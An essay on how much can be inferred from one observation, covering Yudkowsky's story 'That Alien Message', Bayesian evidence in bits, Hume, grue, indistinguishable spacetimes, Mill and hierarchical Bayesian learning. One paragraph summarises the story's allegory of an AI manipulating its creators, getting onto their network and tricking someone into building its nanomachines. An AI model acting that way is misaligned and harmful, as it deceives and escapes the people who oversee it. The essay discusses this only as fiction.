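# How much of the world can be inferred from a single observation?

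## What is claimed about learning from a single observation?

Inference from a single observation means drawing conclusions about the world from one piece of evidence, such as one example, measurement or photograph. Philosophers treat it as part of the problem of induction (how experience of some things can justify beliefs about others), and statisticians face it whenever a sample has only one member. People do it all the time, often well. A child who touches a hot stove once learns not to touch it again. People disagree about how much an ideal reasoner, or even one much better than any human, could infer this way. The boldest well-known claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with an essay in the middle.

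### The flickering stars

The story is set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, and each second one star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as binary digits. Within the first hundred digits, they see that each group of 32 resembles the group before it, and after about five hours, at digit 16,385, the whole pattern roughly starts to repeat. The digits look like a picture arriving row by row, with 512 cells to a row and 32 digits to a cell. The changes stop after a month and a half, at 256 rows, for a total of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 digits.

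Then nothing happens for ten years, during which the theorists narrow their accounts of the grid to two. One treats it as a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as the code for a cellular automaton (an array of cells that change step by step according to a fixed local rule). To guard against theories that only fit the data in hindsight, the theorists occasionally show the first 32 rows to gifted students who have never seen the rest, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

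The first 128 digits of the second grid rule out the leading automaton theories, because the grid looks like the same five-dimensional objects after a small movement. The third grid, which arrives ten years after the second, makes it possible to calculate second derivatives. Two positions of an object give only its average velocity between them, but three positions x₁, x₂ and x₃, each separated from the next by a time τ, give an acceleration of (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/τ². The theorists have to make a major correction to their physics. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

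Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein learned only a tiny part of what he could have from his evidence. He agrees with critics that one can learn only a finite amount from a finite amount of data. He notes that one more binary digit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a digit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. But he thinks the limit on what can be learned is enormously higher than what human scientists achieve.

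He writes that a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) that reasons by Bayes' rule and watches through a webcam would come up with general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of spacetime. One frame might be enough if it showed grass bending under its own weight. Part of his reason is that mathematicians tend to develop ideas before physicists need them. Bernhard Riemann, for example, worked out the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein used it.

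### How strong is the claim?

Having "come up with" a theory can mean several things. In the weakest sense, the superintelligence has thought of general relativity and considers it one of many theories that might be true. In a stronger sense, it judges the theory more likely than nearly every other theory that fits the frames. In the strongest sense, it knows the theory well enough to act on it, for example by correcting a satellite's clocks for the effect of gravity and relying on them to keep time.

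The wording favours the modest reading. Yudkowsky speaks of "direct consideration", and he grants in the same sentence that Newtonian mechanics may rank higher. A summary that the forum LessWrong printed when it reposted the essay in 2012 was more cautious still, and promised only something like Galileo's law of falling bodies, with its constant acceleration, from one or two frames. (Even that is generous by the arithmetic above. Two positions give no acceleration unless the reasoner knows something more, for instance that the object started from rest.)

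The plot, however, relies on the boldest reading. In its second half, the senders turn out to be slow-witted, tentacled creatures whose computer is simulating our universe. The humans work out how such creatures might have evolved and how to manipulate them, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and trick someone into mixing the vials from which their nanomachines will grow. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for the people who built it. But by then the humans have been watching for an immensely long time and have read the aliens' own physics papers. Even within the fiction, their success doesn't show what can be done with three frames, though a reader who remembers the apple and the ending together could easily think it does.

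### Instance, record and case

"A single observation" is also a loose phrase, with at least three meanings. An instance is one member of a kind, such as the first lychee someone eats and finds sweet. A record is one recording, such as a photograph, which may hold millions of values. A case is one outcome of a process that the observer sees only once, such as a traveller's eleven-minute wait for a bus in a town she will never visit again.

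These three cases raise different problems. The lychee eater wants to know about other lychees, and so has to judge how much lychees vary. The person studying the photograph has plenty of data, but all of it comes from one moment and one camera. The traveller has a single number and doesn't know how different it might have been on another day.

Yudkowsky's first grid and each frame of the falling apple are records. The apple is also an instance, because it is one body and general relativity is a theory about all bodies. The superintelligence therefore has to infer the apple's motion from the pixels, then infer a general law from that one apple. A sharper camera helps mostly with the first step.

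### Evidence in bits

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much an observation teaches. Suppose that a bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and that somebody draws one of them at random. There are now two hypotheses, a hypothesis being a candidate account of how the world is, definite enough to give probabilities to observations. The prior is the probability that a learner gives a hypothesis before the observation, in this example one half for each coin, or odds of 1 to 1. The coin lands heads. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to what was in fact observed, which is 1 for the two-headed coin and 1/2 for the fair one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods:

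(1 : 1) × (1 : 1/2) = 2 : 1

The posterior, which is the probability of a hypothesis after the observation, is therefore 2/3 for the two-headed coin.

The head has doubled the odds, and a factor of two in the odds is one bit of evidence. In information theory a bit is also the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally probable. Counting in bits turns the multiplication into addition, as Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, sets out:

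log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(likelihood ratio)

Ten heads in a row give ten bits of evidence that the coin is two-headed, raising the odds from 1 to 1 to 1,024 to 1. If the bag had held a million fair coins for every two-headed one, the same ten bits would raise the odds to only roughly 1 to 1,000.

A single tail, however, rules out the two-headed coin, since that coin has zero probability of landing tails. This is why Yudkowsky's limit is on what a digit can be *expected* to eliminate. After twenty heads from a coin drawn from the original bag, the odds are about a million to one that it is two-headed. One tail would then eliminate a hypothesis that held nearly all the probability, but the learner should not expect one.

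Yudkowsky warns in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* that bits of evidence differ from the digits on a disk, and either number can exceed the other. In Arthur Frost's 2024 animated adaptation of the story, the characters attribute their success to the "sixteen million bits" they got from four grids. That figure counts digits (four times 4,194,304 is 16,777,216), and the amount of evidence must be lower because neighbouring cells resemble one another. A few spoken words can provide a surprising amount of evidence. Mark Xu generously puts the prior odds that a stranger shares his name at one in a million, and the odds after the stranger introduces himself by that name at about 20 to 1. That is a factor of twenty million, or about 24 bits, from one short sentence. The sentence provides that much evidence only to a listener who already knows what names are and that people seldom lie about theirs.

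Nobody has counted how many bits of evidence it would take to reach general relativity. Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Arrogance*, however, that finding the right theory takes almost as much evidence as justifying belief in it. With a hundred million candidates, a learner needs about 27 bits to single out the correct one for attention, and only a few more to be confident in it. In his example of a lottery with 131,115,985 possible combinations, 28 bits of evidence make a ticket a 2 to 1 favourite to win, and 34 bits make it a 128 to 1 favourite. He concludes that Einstein, having found the right equations, probably had enough evidence to be sure of them before the eclipse observations of 1919 tested them.

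A commenter who posted as Robin_Hanson2 replied that most theorists who feel sure of a theory are wrong, and that Einstein may have been a confident theorist who got lucky. Yudkowsky's later essay *Einstein's Speed* answers that the space of theories is too large for pure luck, and that Einstein was right several times in a row. That is a fair reply about Einstein, but it defends the general argument less well, because a guess can be part evidence and part luck, and when many people are guessing, one of them may find the truth with less than 27 bits of evidence.

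The argument also assumes a reasoner that can consider only a few theories at a time. Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight, considers every computable theory before it sees any data. For such a reasoner, the modest reading of the apple claim is true whatever the camera records, so the claim is informative only about reasoners that must choose which theories to consider.

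### What the answer depends on

Much depends on the prior. The humans in the story start with calculus, vector spaces and centuries of physics, and a reader called Caledonian2 objected in the comments on *That Alien Message* that their minds had also developed on far richer data than the stars provided. Frost's version adds the explicit assumption that the patterns behind the grids would tend to be simple, as they are in our world. Einstein had prior knowledge too. According to Yudkowsky in *Einstein's Speed*, he had almost no experimental data except a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which he used only as a final check. He relied on the other laws of physics, from which he had learned what a law tends to look like. Yudkowsky does not say how much of this the superintelligence behind the webcam already knows, and the claim changes greatly depending on the answer.

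The sensor limits what information reaches the learner. Another commenter, Marcello, spent five minutes listing what a video of a falling rock might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and, from the spectrum of the light, the chemical composition of the lamp or star that produced it. Someone replied years later that a colour camera reduces the spectrum to three numbers per pixel, and that the resolution might well be too low to show air resistance.

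A learner needs computing power because it cannot use evidence without working out what each hypothesis predicts. The story provides plenty of it by giving a planet of geniuses ten years for every frame. One reader of Frost's version complained that the humans have a whole universe to compute with, whereas a real AI would have whatever hardware people let it use.

The last factor is whether the learner can intervene. One commenter wrote that to find out what dropping does to a rock, you have to drop one and compare it with a rock that you did not drop. Yudkowsky has since granted part of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page says that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but that they would need far fewer experiments than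 people suppose. In the story, the aliens take a million years to explain how to signal back, so until then the humans can learn about the other universe only by watching.

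## Why can data alone not pick out one hypothesis?

A woman who has eaten one sweet lychee expects the next one to be sweet, though nothing she has tasted rules out a sour one. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what reasoning takes people from things they have observed to things they have not, and he could find none. His argument, which he had first published in 1739, applies to a thousand lychees as much as to one, so more data would not answer it.

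### Hume's argument

Hume's own example was bread. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. He thought that reasoning of this sort would need a principle that the things we have not experienced resemble the things we have. Philosophers call it the uniformity principle. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, breaks the argument into eight premises, which in plainer words are these:

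1. Every argument is either demonstrative (it works by thought alone, as in geometry) or probable (it relies on experience).
2. The inference from past bread to the next loaf presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. Anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction, since we can easily imagine nature changing its course tomorrow.
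5. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that principle.
6. An argument may not presuppose what it sets out to establish.
7. If there is no argument for the uniformity principle, no chain of reasoning leads to the conclusion of an inference that presupposes it.
8. An inference with no chain of reasoning behind it is not justified.

Premises 3 and 4 exclude a demonstrative argument for uniformity, and 5 and 6 exclude a probable one. Since there is no other kind of argument, our confidence that the next loaf will nourish us is unjustified. Scholars disagree about whether Hume himself went as far as premise 8, though he didn't advise people to stop making such inferences. Some read him as making a psychological claim, that people expect future loaves to be like past ones out of habit rather than reasoning.

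Defending induction on the grounds that it has worked well so far means reasoning from the past to the future again, which is the circle that premise 6 rules out. Some philosophers accept this kind of circle because the argument uses induction as a rule, not as a premise. But a perverse rule can be defended in the same way. Suppose someone always expects the opposite of what she has mostly seen. Her predictions have mostly failed, so by her own rule she should expect them to succeed from now on.

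### Grue

Accepting Hume's principle helps little, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. Henderson gives the example that having been under forty on every birthday so far is no reason for a person to expect to be under forty on the next. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the point in 1955 with an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if and only if either someone observes it before a time *t* and it is green, or nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue.

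Let *t* be the start of the year 2100. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and by the definition every one of them is also grue. If all emeralds are green, one that a miner first digs up in 2101 will be green. If all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. (No emerald has to change colour for this. The hypothesis is only that the ones people find later are different.)

The green and grue hypotheses both give probability 1 to each green emerald seen before 2100, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and each observation provides log₂ 1 = 0 bits of evidence for one over the other. A jeweller who has examined a million emeralds has plenty of evidence that they aren't all red, but no more evidence for green over grue than someone who has examined one. Observing green emeralds before 2100 therefore leaves a person's initial odds between the two hypotheses unchanged.

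Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to disqualify it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Let *bleen* mean blue if observed before *t* and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our "green" as grue if observed before *t* and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word defined with a date.

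Several philosophers have concluded that Hume's second premise is wrong as stated. Each inference presupposes something, but they need not all presuppose the same thing. The lychee eater assumes that fruit of one species tastes much alike, and the jeweller assumes that a crystal's colour has nothing to do with when it was discovered. Both could defend their assumptions by pointing to other observations, but those would rest on further assumptions. Hume's circle then becomes a regress, and philosophers disagree about whether that is any better. Someone with only one observation must already have the assumption she needs, because the observation can't supply it.

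### Counting the possibilities

The same difficulty appears without any odd words in a problem small enough that we can count the hypotheses. Suppose three switches control a lamp in some unknown way. The switches have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings, and the lamp is either on or off for each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions from switch settings to lamp states.

Each new setting the experimenter tries eliminates half of the remaining functions, so one trial leaves 128, two leave 64, and seven leave 2. Suppose the lamp stayed off in all seven trials and the only untried setting has every switch up. One of the two functions that fit these results keeps the lamp off at every setting, and the other lights it only when all three switches are up. If the experimenter began by treating all 256 functions as equally probable, she has learned seven bits about the wiring but still knows nothing about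 what the lamp will do at the eighth setting.

She is no better off after only one trial, because half of the 128 remaining functions light the lamp at any given untried setting. Any method she uses to predict untried settings will therefore be right half the time on average over all the functions, even one that always bets against the apparent pattern. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

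The average treats all functions as equally probable, but nobody has to hold that prior. It amounts to a strong belief that the eight settings are unrelated, as though someone had tossed a fair coin for each, even though it may look like an admission of ignorance. A person who holds this belief cannot learn anything about one setting by observing the others.

An experimenter who is sure that at most one of a lamp's three switches matters has only eight functions to consider. The lamp may be always on or always off, or it may follow one of the switches, or do the reverse of one of them. Three trials are enough to identify the function: all switches down, then only the first down, then only the second down. She can then predict the lamp's state at the five settings she never tried. Even one trial helps her. If the lamp is off with all the switches down, four functions remain, and only one of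 them lights the lamp when she raises the third switch alone. If she thought the eight equally probable, the odds are now 3 to 1 that it will stay off. But if two switches matter after all, her confident predictions may be wrong.

There is also no one obvious way to treat all possibilities equally. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn that holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion, putting it back each time. A learner who thinks every proportion equally probable should use a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace derived. After *n* white balls in *N* draws, the probability that the next ball is white is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is 2/3 after a single white ball. A learner who thinks every *sequence* of colours equally probable should keep that probability at 1/2, whatever colours have been drawn.

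Many Bayesians have concluded that Bayes' rule can't supply the prior it starts from and was never meant to. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, traces the classic defence of this position to the philosopher Colin Howson, who held that the problem of induction was to say what makes an inductive inference sound. On his view, Bayes' rule does for induction roughly what logic does for deduction. It determines what follows from a prior and an observation, but the conclusion is only as trustworthy as the prior. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Hume's question of why anyone should trust the prior.

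### Universes that nobody could tell apart

Philosophers speak of underdetermination when several incompatible hypotheses fit all the evidence equally well. Physics has a case that is harder to dismiss as wordplay than grue, because the rival hypotheses come out of an accepted theory. The case concerns the shape of the whole universe. *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes* (Norton, 2009) introduces it with an ant that lives on an endless flat sheet of paper and can survey only the 10,000 square feet around it. Wherever the ant goes, it can't tell whether the sheet is flat or rolled into a cylinder a mile around.

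In general relativity, a spacetime is an entire universe, past and future, together with its geometry. An observer at a given place and moment can have received signals from only part of it. Her *observational past* is the set of events from which something slower than light could have reached her. In 1977 David Malament, building on examples by Clark Glymour, defined what it means for spacetimes to be observationally indistinguishable, and Manchak later adopted his definition. One spacetime is observationally indistinguishable from another if, for every event in the first, some event in the second has an observational past with exactly the same geometry. An observer in the first can then never establish that she isn't in the second, even if some observers in the second could establish that they aren't in the first.

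Malament suspected that nearly every spacetime has such a counterpart, and he described how to build one. The construction starts with a list of events whose observational pasts together cover the whole spacetime. It lays copies of these regions side by side and fills the gaps between them with any smooth stretch of spacetime. Every observer in the original has a double in the new spacetime, but the new spacetime as a whole is a different universe. Malament called this a sketch, not a proof.

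Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, supplied the proof and strengthened the result. He took infinitely many copies of the original spacetime, cut slits in them where the chosen observers could not see, and joined the copies through the slits into an endless chain, with no arbitrary filling. Every small piece of the chain is also a small piece of the original, so any law that holds locally in the original, such as Einstein's equation, also holds in the chain.

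The theorem assumes classical general relativity, with a smooth four-dimensional spacetime and a consistent direction of time. It excludes spacetimes that Manchak calls "causally bizarre", in which some observer could see the entire universe from one event, including her own future. Only local conditions are sure to carry over to the counterpart. A condition is local if any two spacetimes that match region by small region either both satisfy it or both fail it. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the geometry of her observational past completely and without error, which is more than a real observer could know. Looking at the stars as well wouldn't help her, because Malament's construction can copy matter along with geometry.

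Malament gives the example of a path by which a signal could return to its own past. If a universe contains such a path, some observer in it will be in a position to find out, but if it doesn't, nobody in it will ever know that for certain.

An observational past is the largest record anyone could have, and even a perfect one does not determine the overall shape of the universe. This doesn't imply that laws are equally hard to find, because the two spacetimes obey the same local laws. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent anyone from inferring general relativity from falling bodies or any other data. It shows that someone could know the right law and have perfect data and still be unable to deduce what lies out of view.

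Norton denies that this is underdetermination of *theory*, because general relativity has no rival here and the question is only which of its universes is ours. He adds that the theorem mainly concerns deduction. Manchak's observer is allowed to assume that local laws hold everywhere, but people make other inductions too. Nobody has ever seen a passage open into a duplicate universe, so we expect never to see one. Norton finds that inference irresistible, but it troubles him that he can't say what justifies it.

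He compares it with radioactive decay. An atom has an even chance of decaying within one half-life, so its chance of decaying within ten is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.999. That probability comes from quantum theory, which experiments support. General relativity permits the various universes but assigns them no probabilities.

General principles don't settle the choice either. In a universe that simply stops at some moment, everyone until then has found that one millisecond always follows another, so it is natural to infer that time will continue. But people in a universe heading for a final collapse, where time really does end, would have the same record, so the principle that what has always happened will go on happening can't be right in general. Principles can also conflict. Simplicity favours a universe that contains everything once over one that contains it 27 times, but the old metaphysical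 idea that nature makes whatever it can make, which physicists sometimes invoke against universes that stop early, seems to favour the 27 copies. Norton, who holds that good inductions rest on particular facts rather than universal rules, could find no facts to support these inferences and concluded that induction has less reach than he had thought.

Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!*, question whether the rival universes deserve to be taken seriously. They argue that a spacetime can match a physically reasonable one region by region without being physically reasonable itself, and they propose a further condition that Manchak's chains fail. That condition can't be local, since the chains share all the local features of the original spacetime. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025) made the general point that choosing between the universes requires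 an assumption about the universe as a whole, which no observation could justify. I suspect most physicists would make that assumption anyway.

### Which replies help when there is only one observation?

People prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the same data, usually with good results. The most common explanation is that they prefer simple hypotheses. This preference is part of the prior, so it helps as much with one observation as with a million. The experimenter who thought that at most one switch mattered had such a preference, and it gave her 3 to 1 odds after one trial. But "all emeralds are grue" is as short a sentence as "all emeralds are green", so preferring simple hypotheses also requires choosing a language in which to measure simplicity. Even Solomonoff induction, which favors short programs, requires a choice of computer.

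Another reply is that the world comes already sorted into natural kinds, which are groupings that don't depend on human interests, such as the chemical elements. Green things may form a natural kind, but grue things plainly don't. The light a crystal absorbs depends on its atoms, which are the same whether or not a miner has found them yet. Norton makes the related argument that grue poses a new problem only for someone who rewrites all of science in terms like grue, and that the rewritten science might then state the same facts in another notation. Someone who knows that she is dealing with a natural kind, and which properties its members share, can learn a lot from a single specimen. But that knowledge comes from many earlier observations, so it is a little misleading to say that she has only one.

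The remaining hope is that the prior won't matter for long, because people who start with different opinions will come to agree as evidence accumulates. Often they do. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap generalised Laplace's rule by adding a number *k* for how firmly a learner holds to her initial even odds. For an urn with two colours, after *N* draws that were all white, she gives the next ball a probability of (*N* + *k*)/(*N* + 2*k*) of being white. Here are two learners with very different values of *k*:

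| White balls drawn, with no black | Probability of white next, *k* = 0.1 | Probability of white next, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 92% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

When two people start with different opinions about what will be drawn, their conclusions after one draw depend almost entirely on how strongly they held those opinions. This hardly matters after a thousand draws, when they nearly agree. Both also assume from the start that the order of the draws makes no difference, which Henderson describes as a natural way to formalise Hume's uniformity. Someone who thinks all sequences are equally probable will never come to agree with them. Opinions also don't converge when two hypotheses give the same probability to everything that anyone will observe, as green and grue do until 2100.

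A more recent reply to Hume, which the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has done most to develop, also relies on a long run. The policy is to compare the track records of all available prediction methods and follow whichever have done best. Its defenders aim to prove first that doing this is optimal, then that it favours ordinary induction in our world. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, disputes the second step. Even if that step is sound, someone making her first observation has no track records to compare.

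## When does one case support a general rule?

A single observation can sometimes seem to settle a general question. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the example of a chemist who announces the properties of a newly discovered substance. If we trust the chemist's work, we expect every other sample to have the same properties, even if he examined only one. Mill contrasted this with the generalization that all crows are black. Even if every crow anyone had seen was black, he thought, we should believe a reliable witness who reported catching a grey one in some half-explored country. Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes "sufficient for a complete induction" when in other cases "myriads of concurring instances" do so little. He added that anyone who could answer this would have solved the problem of induction.

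Hume had noticed the same thing when he wrote that eggs look as alike as anything can, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. But Hume asked whether any inference of this kind is justified, whereas Mill assumed that some are and wanted to know which.

Mill's own answer relied on causes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumed that each type of event has uniform causes, started from a provisional list of possible causes in the case at hand, and eliminated candidates by comparing cases. On this approach, a single comparison can support a general rule. Suppose a gardener takes two cuttings from one plant and treats them alike, except that she keeps one in the dark, and that one turns pale. If nothing else differed, the darkness caused the change and should turn other cuttings pale too. But her conclusion is only as reliable as her belief that nothing else differed.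 The method also doesn't explain why a chemist who has made no comparison may generalise from one sample.

### What people expect of metals, birds and tribes

In 1983 the psychologist Richard Nisbett and three colleagues published an experiment that asked ordinary people a question close to Mill's. They had 46 students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never taken a college statistics course, imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. In the scenario, the students found a rare element called floridium, which conducted electricity and burned with a green flame; a blue bird, the shreeble, which nested in a eucalyptus tree; and a brown-skinned, obese man of the Barratos tribe. For each property, the students estimated what percentage of all floridium samples, shreebles or male Barratos would share it. Some read about one example of each, some about three and some about twenty,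 and all the examples of a kind had the same properties.

Most of the students were willing to generalise from one piece of floridium. The most common estimate was 100% for both of its properties and for the tribe's skin colour, whether the students had read about one example or twenty. They were more cautious about the shreeble, a bird, and most cautious about obesity. On the whole, they generalised less boldly from twenty shreebles or twenty obese tribesmen than from a single piece of floridium. Extra examples clearly raised the estimates only for obesity.

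The students also explained each estimate. The table shows how many said that things of that kind are alike in the respect in question, how many said that they vary, and the average estimate for each group. It pools the three sample sizes and leaves out students who gave other reasons.

| Property | Said "alike" | Their estimate | Said "varied" | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
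| Floridium burns green | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Barratos are brown-skinned | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

People seem to generalise from one example of a kind when they already believe that the kind varies little in the relevant respect. The students' explanations alone don't prove this, since a student could have picked a number first and found a reason afterwards. But in another experiment, the same researchers tried to change the belief. They showed Michigan students videos in which a male student made a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and asked how many of a hundred students would choose as he did. Some viewers had first listed the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university, which was meant to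 remind them how similar its students were. These viewers generalised more from the one student they saw.

This explains when people generalise better than it explains when they are right to do so. Making a list had given the viewers no new information about anyone's taste in music. Earlier, George Quattrone and Edward Jones had found that students at Princeton and Rutgers generalised more readily about the other university than about their own, perhaps because a group looks more uniform to people who hardly know it. Unfamiliarity may likewise make a newcomer to an island too ready to generalise.

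### When one example proves a rule

Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), asked what a computer would have to know to draw such conclusions validly. In one of their examples, Bob and John both own 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same model. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's is red, we can't infer the colour of Bob's. Neither similarity nor the number of examples can explain the difference, because both arguments compare the same two cars and rely on a single example. Davies and Russell make the same point about a robin that has a scratch on its beak and legs longer than its beak. People would expect the next robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have the scratch.

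The missing premise can't simply be that all Mustangs of this model are worth $3,500, because then nobody would need to look at John's car. It has to be weak enough to leave the price open and strong enough for one car to settle it. Davies and Russell proposed a premise of this form, which they called a determination:

∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) or ∀x (P(x) → ¬Q(x))

In words, either everything that is P is also Q, or nothing that is P is Q. Let P be "is a sample of floridium" and Q "conducts electricity". A single sample that conducts refutes the second half, so the first half must be true and all floridium conducts. The step from one case to all cases is now a deduction. For properties that come in more than two values, such as prices, the premise is that any two things with the same value of F also have the same value of G:

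∀x, y (F(x) = F(y) → G(x) = G(y))

They also described how a program could use such premises. Suppose it has to find out Jack's native language, and its database records that Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is Italian, male, six feet tall and a native speaker of Italian. Jill is British, female, five feet ten and a native speaker of English. A program that looks for the person most like Jack chooses Giuseppe and answers "Italian". A program that contains the determination "nationality fixes native language" searches for someone else of Jack's nationality, finds Jill and answers "English" without comparing heights.

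One example is enough when the explorer already knows that species determines colour, because that knowledge rules out nearly all the possibilities. Imagine an island with a thousand shreebles, each of which could be any of ten colours. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to colour them, but only ten if the species determines the colour, and the explorer learns which of the ten is right from the first bird she sees. If she thought the ten equally probable, she gains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information from that bird. The experimenter who was sure that at most one of a lamp's three switches mattered had also narrowed the possibilities in advance.

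Determinations don't solve the grue problem, however. "Either all emeralds are grue or none are" has the same form as "either all emeralds are green or none are", and one green emerald seen today lets the learner validly infer from the first that all emeralds are grue and from the second that all are green. She therefore has to choose between "green" and "grue" when she chooses the determination.

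Most determinations outside mathematics also have exceptions. Davies and Russell made an exception for the Swiss, and would have needed others for Belgians and Canadians. Davies proposed a statistical counterpart for such cases, called uniformity, in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988).

Davies and Russell suggested four ways to learn that nationality fixes native language. A learner might deduce it from other known facts, infer it from individual people, infer it from a collection of particular rules ("Italians speak Italian"), or generalise from narrower determinations. They left the details to later work. The last three ways are themselves inductions, so Mill's question arises again at a higher level, about how many people, from how many countries, someone must have met to learn that nationality fixes native language.

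### Learning how much bags vary

Goodman, the inventor of grue, had described a case in which the higher-level knowledge comes from ordinary experience. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. She then draws one black marble from a new bag and expects the rest of that bag to be black. She could normally infer little about a bag from one marble, but she has learned that each bag in this stack holds marbles of only one colour. Goodman called this kind of belief an overhypothesis. It amounts to a determination, since the bag a marble comes from fixes its colour.

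Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner can use Bayes' rule to learn about individual bags and about bags in general at the same time. A simplified version of their model needs only one number, *a*, to describe how bags vary. Write θ for the share of black marbles in a bag. Before drawing from it, the learner gives each possible share a probability density proportional to

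θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(a−1)

Statisticians call this a Beta(*a*, *a*) distribution. When *a* is close to zero, nearly every bag is almost entirely one colour. When *a* is 1, all shares are equally probable, and when *a* is large, nearly every bag is about half black and half white.

Black and white are equally common overall, so the first marble from a new bag is black with probability 1/2. The probability that the first two are both black is the average value of θ², which for this distribution is (*a* + 1)/(2(2*a* + 1)). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that a black marble will be followed by another:

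P(second black, given first black) = (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1)

After drawing one black marble, the learner's probability that the next one is black is 0.99 for *a* = 0.01, 0.67 for *a* = 1 and 0.50 for *a* = 100. The same observation can therefore leave her almost certain or no better than guessing, depending on *a*.

The formula is Carnap's rule for a single draw, with *a* in place of *k*. Unlike *k*, which described the learner, *a* describes the bags, so the learner can be wrong about it and can use evidence from other bags to correct her mistake.

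Suppose she considers only those three values of *a* and thinks them equally probable. If she draws one black marble from a bag without having seen any others, her probability that the next is black is the average of the three figures above, about 72%. Now suppose she had earlier drawn two marbles from each of ten other bags. The probability that two marbles from a bag match is also (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1), so if all ten pairs matched, the likelihoods are:

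- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.91 for *a* = 0.01
- 0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.017 for *a* = 1
- 0.50¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 for *a* = 100

The learner is now 98% sure that *a* is 0.01, and one black marble from a new bag makes her about 98% sure that the next will be black. If only five of the ten pairs had matched, the same marble would have made her only 56% sure.

She couldn't have learned this by drawing one marble from each bag, however many bags she tried. A single marble is as likely to be black as white whatever *a* is, so it is no evidence of how bags vary. Kemp and colleagues compared ways of dividing 64 draws among bags that were each uniform in colour. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, their model's estimates were confident for those two bags but uncertain for bags in general. One marble from each of 64 bags gave no information about variation within bags. Two marbles from each of 32 bags worked best. Learning from one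 example of a new kind therefore depends on having seen at least two examples of some earlier kinds.

They also applied the full model to the Barratos. They gave it invented data on twenty members of each of twenty other tribes, in which skin colour never varied within a tribe but the share of obese members ranged from 10% to 40% across tribes. Given one brown-skinned, obese member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99% of the tribe would be brown-skinned, but it needed many more examples before it predicted that most were obese. A version that could not learn from the other tribes gave 75% for both, which is what the marble formula gives for *a* = 1/2. Because the modellers chose the data to fit, the simulation shows only that experience *could* produce the pattern Nisbett's students showed, not that the students acquired their beliefs this way.

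Small children provide better evidence. Children of about two expect things with the same name to have the same shape, so they extend a new word by shape more readily than by colour or texture. In a 2002 study by Linda Smith and colleagues, an experimenter played with 17-month-olds for eight weeks using eight objects, two from each of four made-up categories. The two objects in a category shared a name and a shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The children then saw one object from a new category and had to find another of the same kind among three objects, one matching it in shape, one in texture and one in colour. They chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% when the experiment was repeated, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Children of 19 months do not normally do this, so playing with the eight objects had apparently taught them to expect objects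 of the same kind to share a shape, even in a new category.

One result fits Kemp and colleagues' model less well. When the experimenter put the pairs together without naming them, the children did not extend the lesson to new categories, though the model would have if it had been given the groupings. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have realised that each pair was meant to form a category. Another possibility is that children learn something specifically about names.

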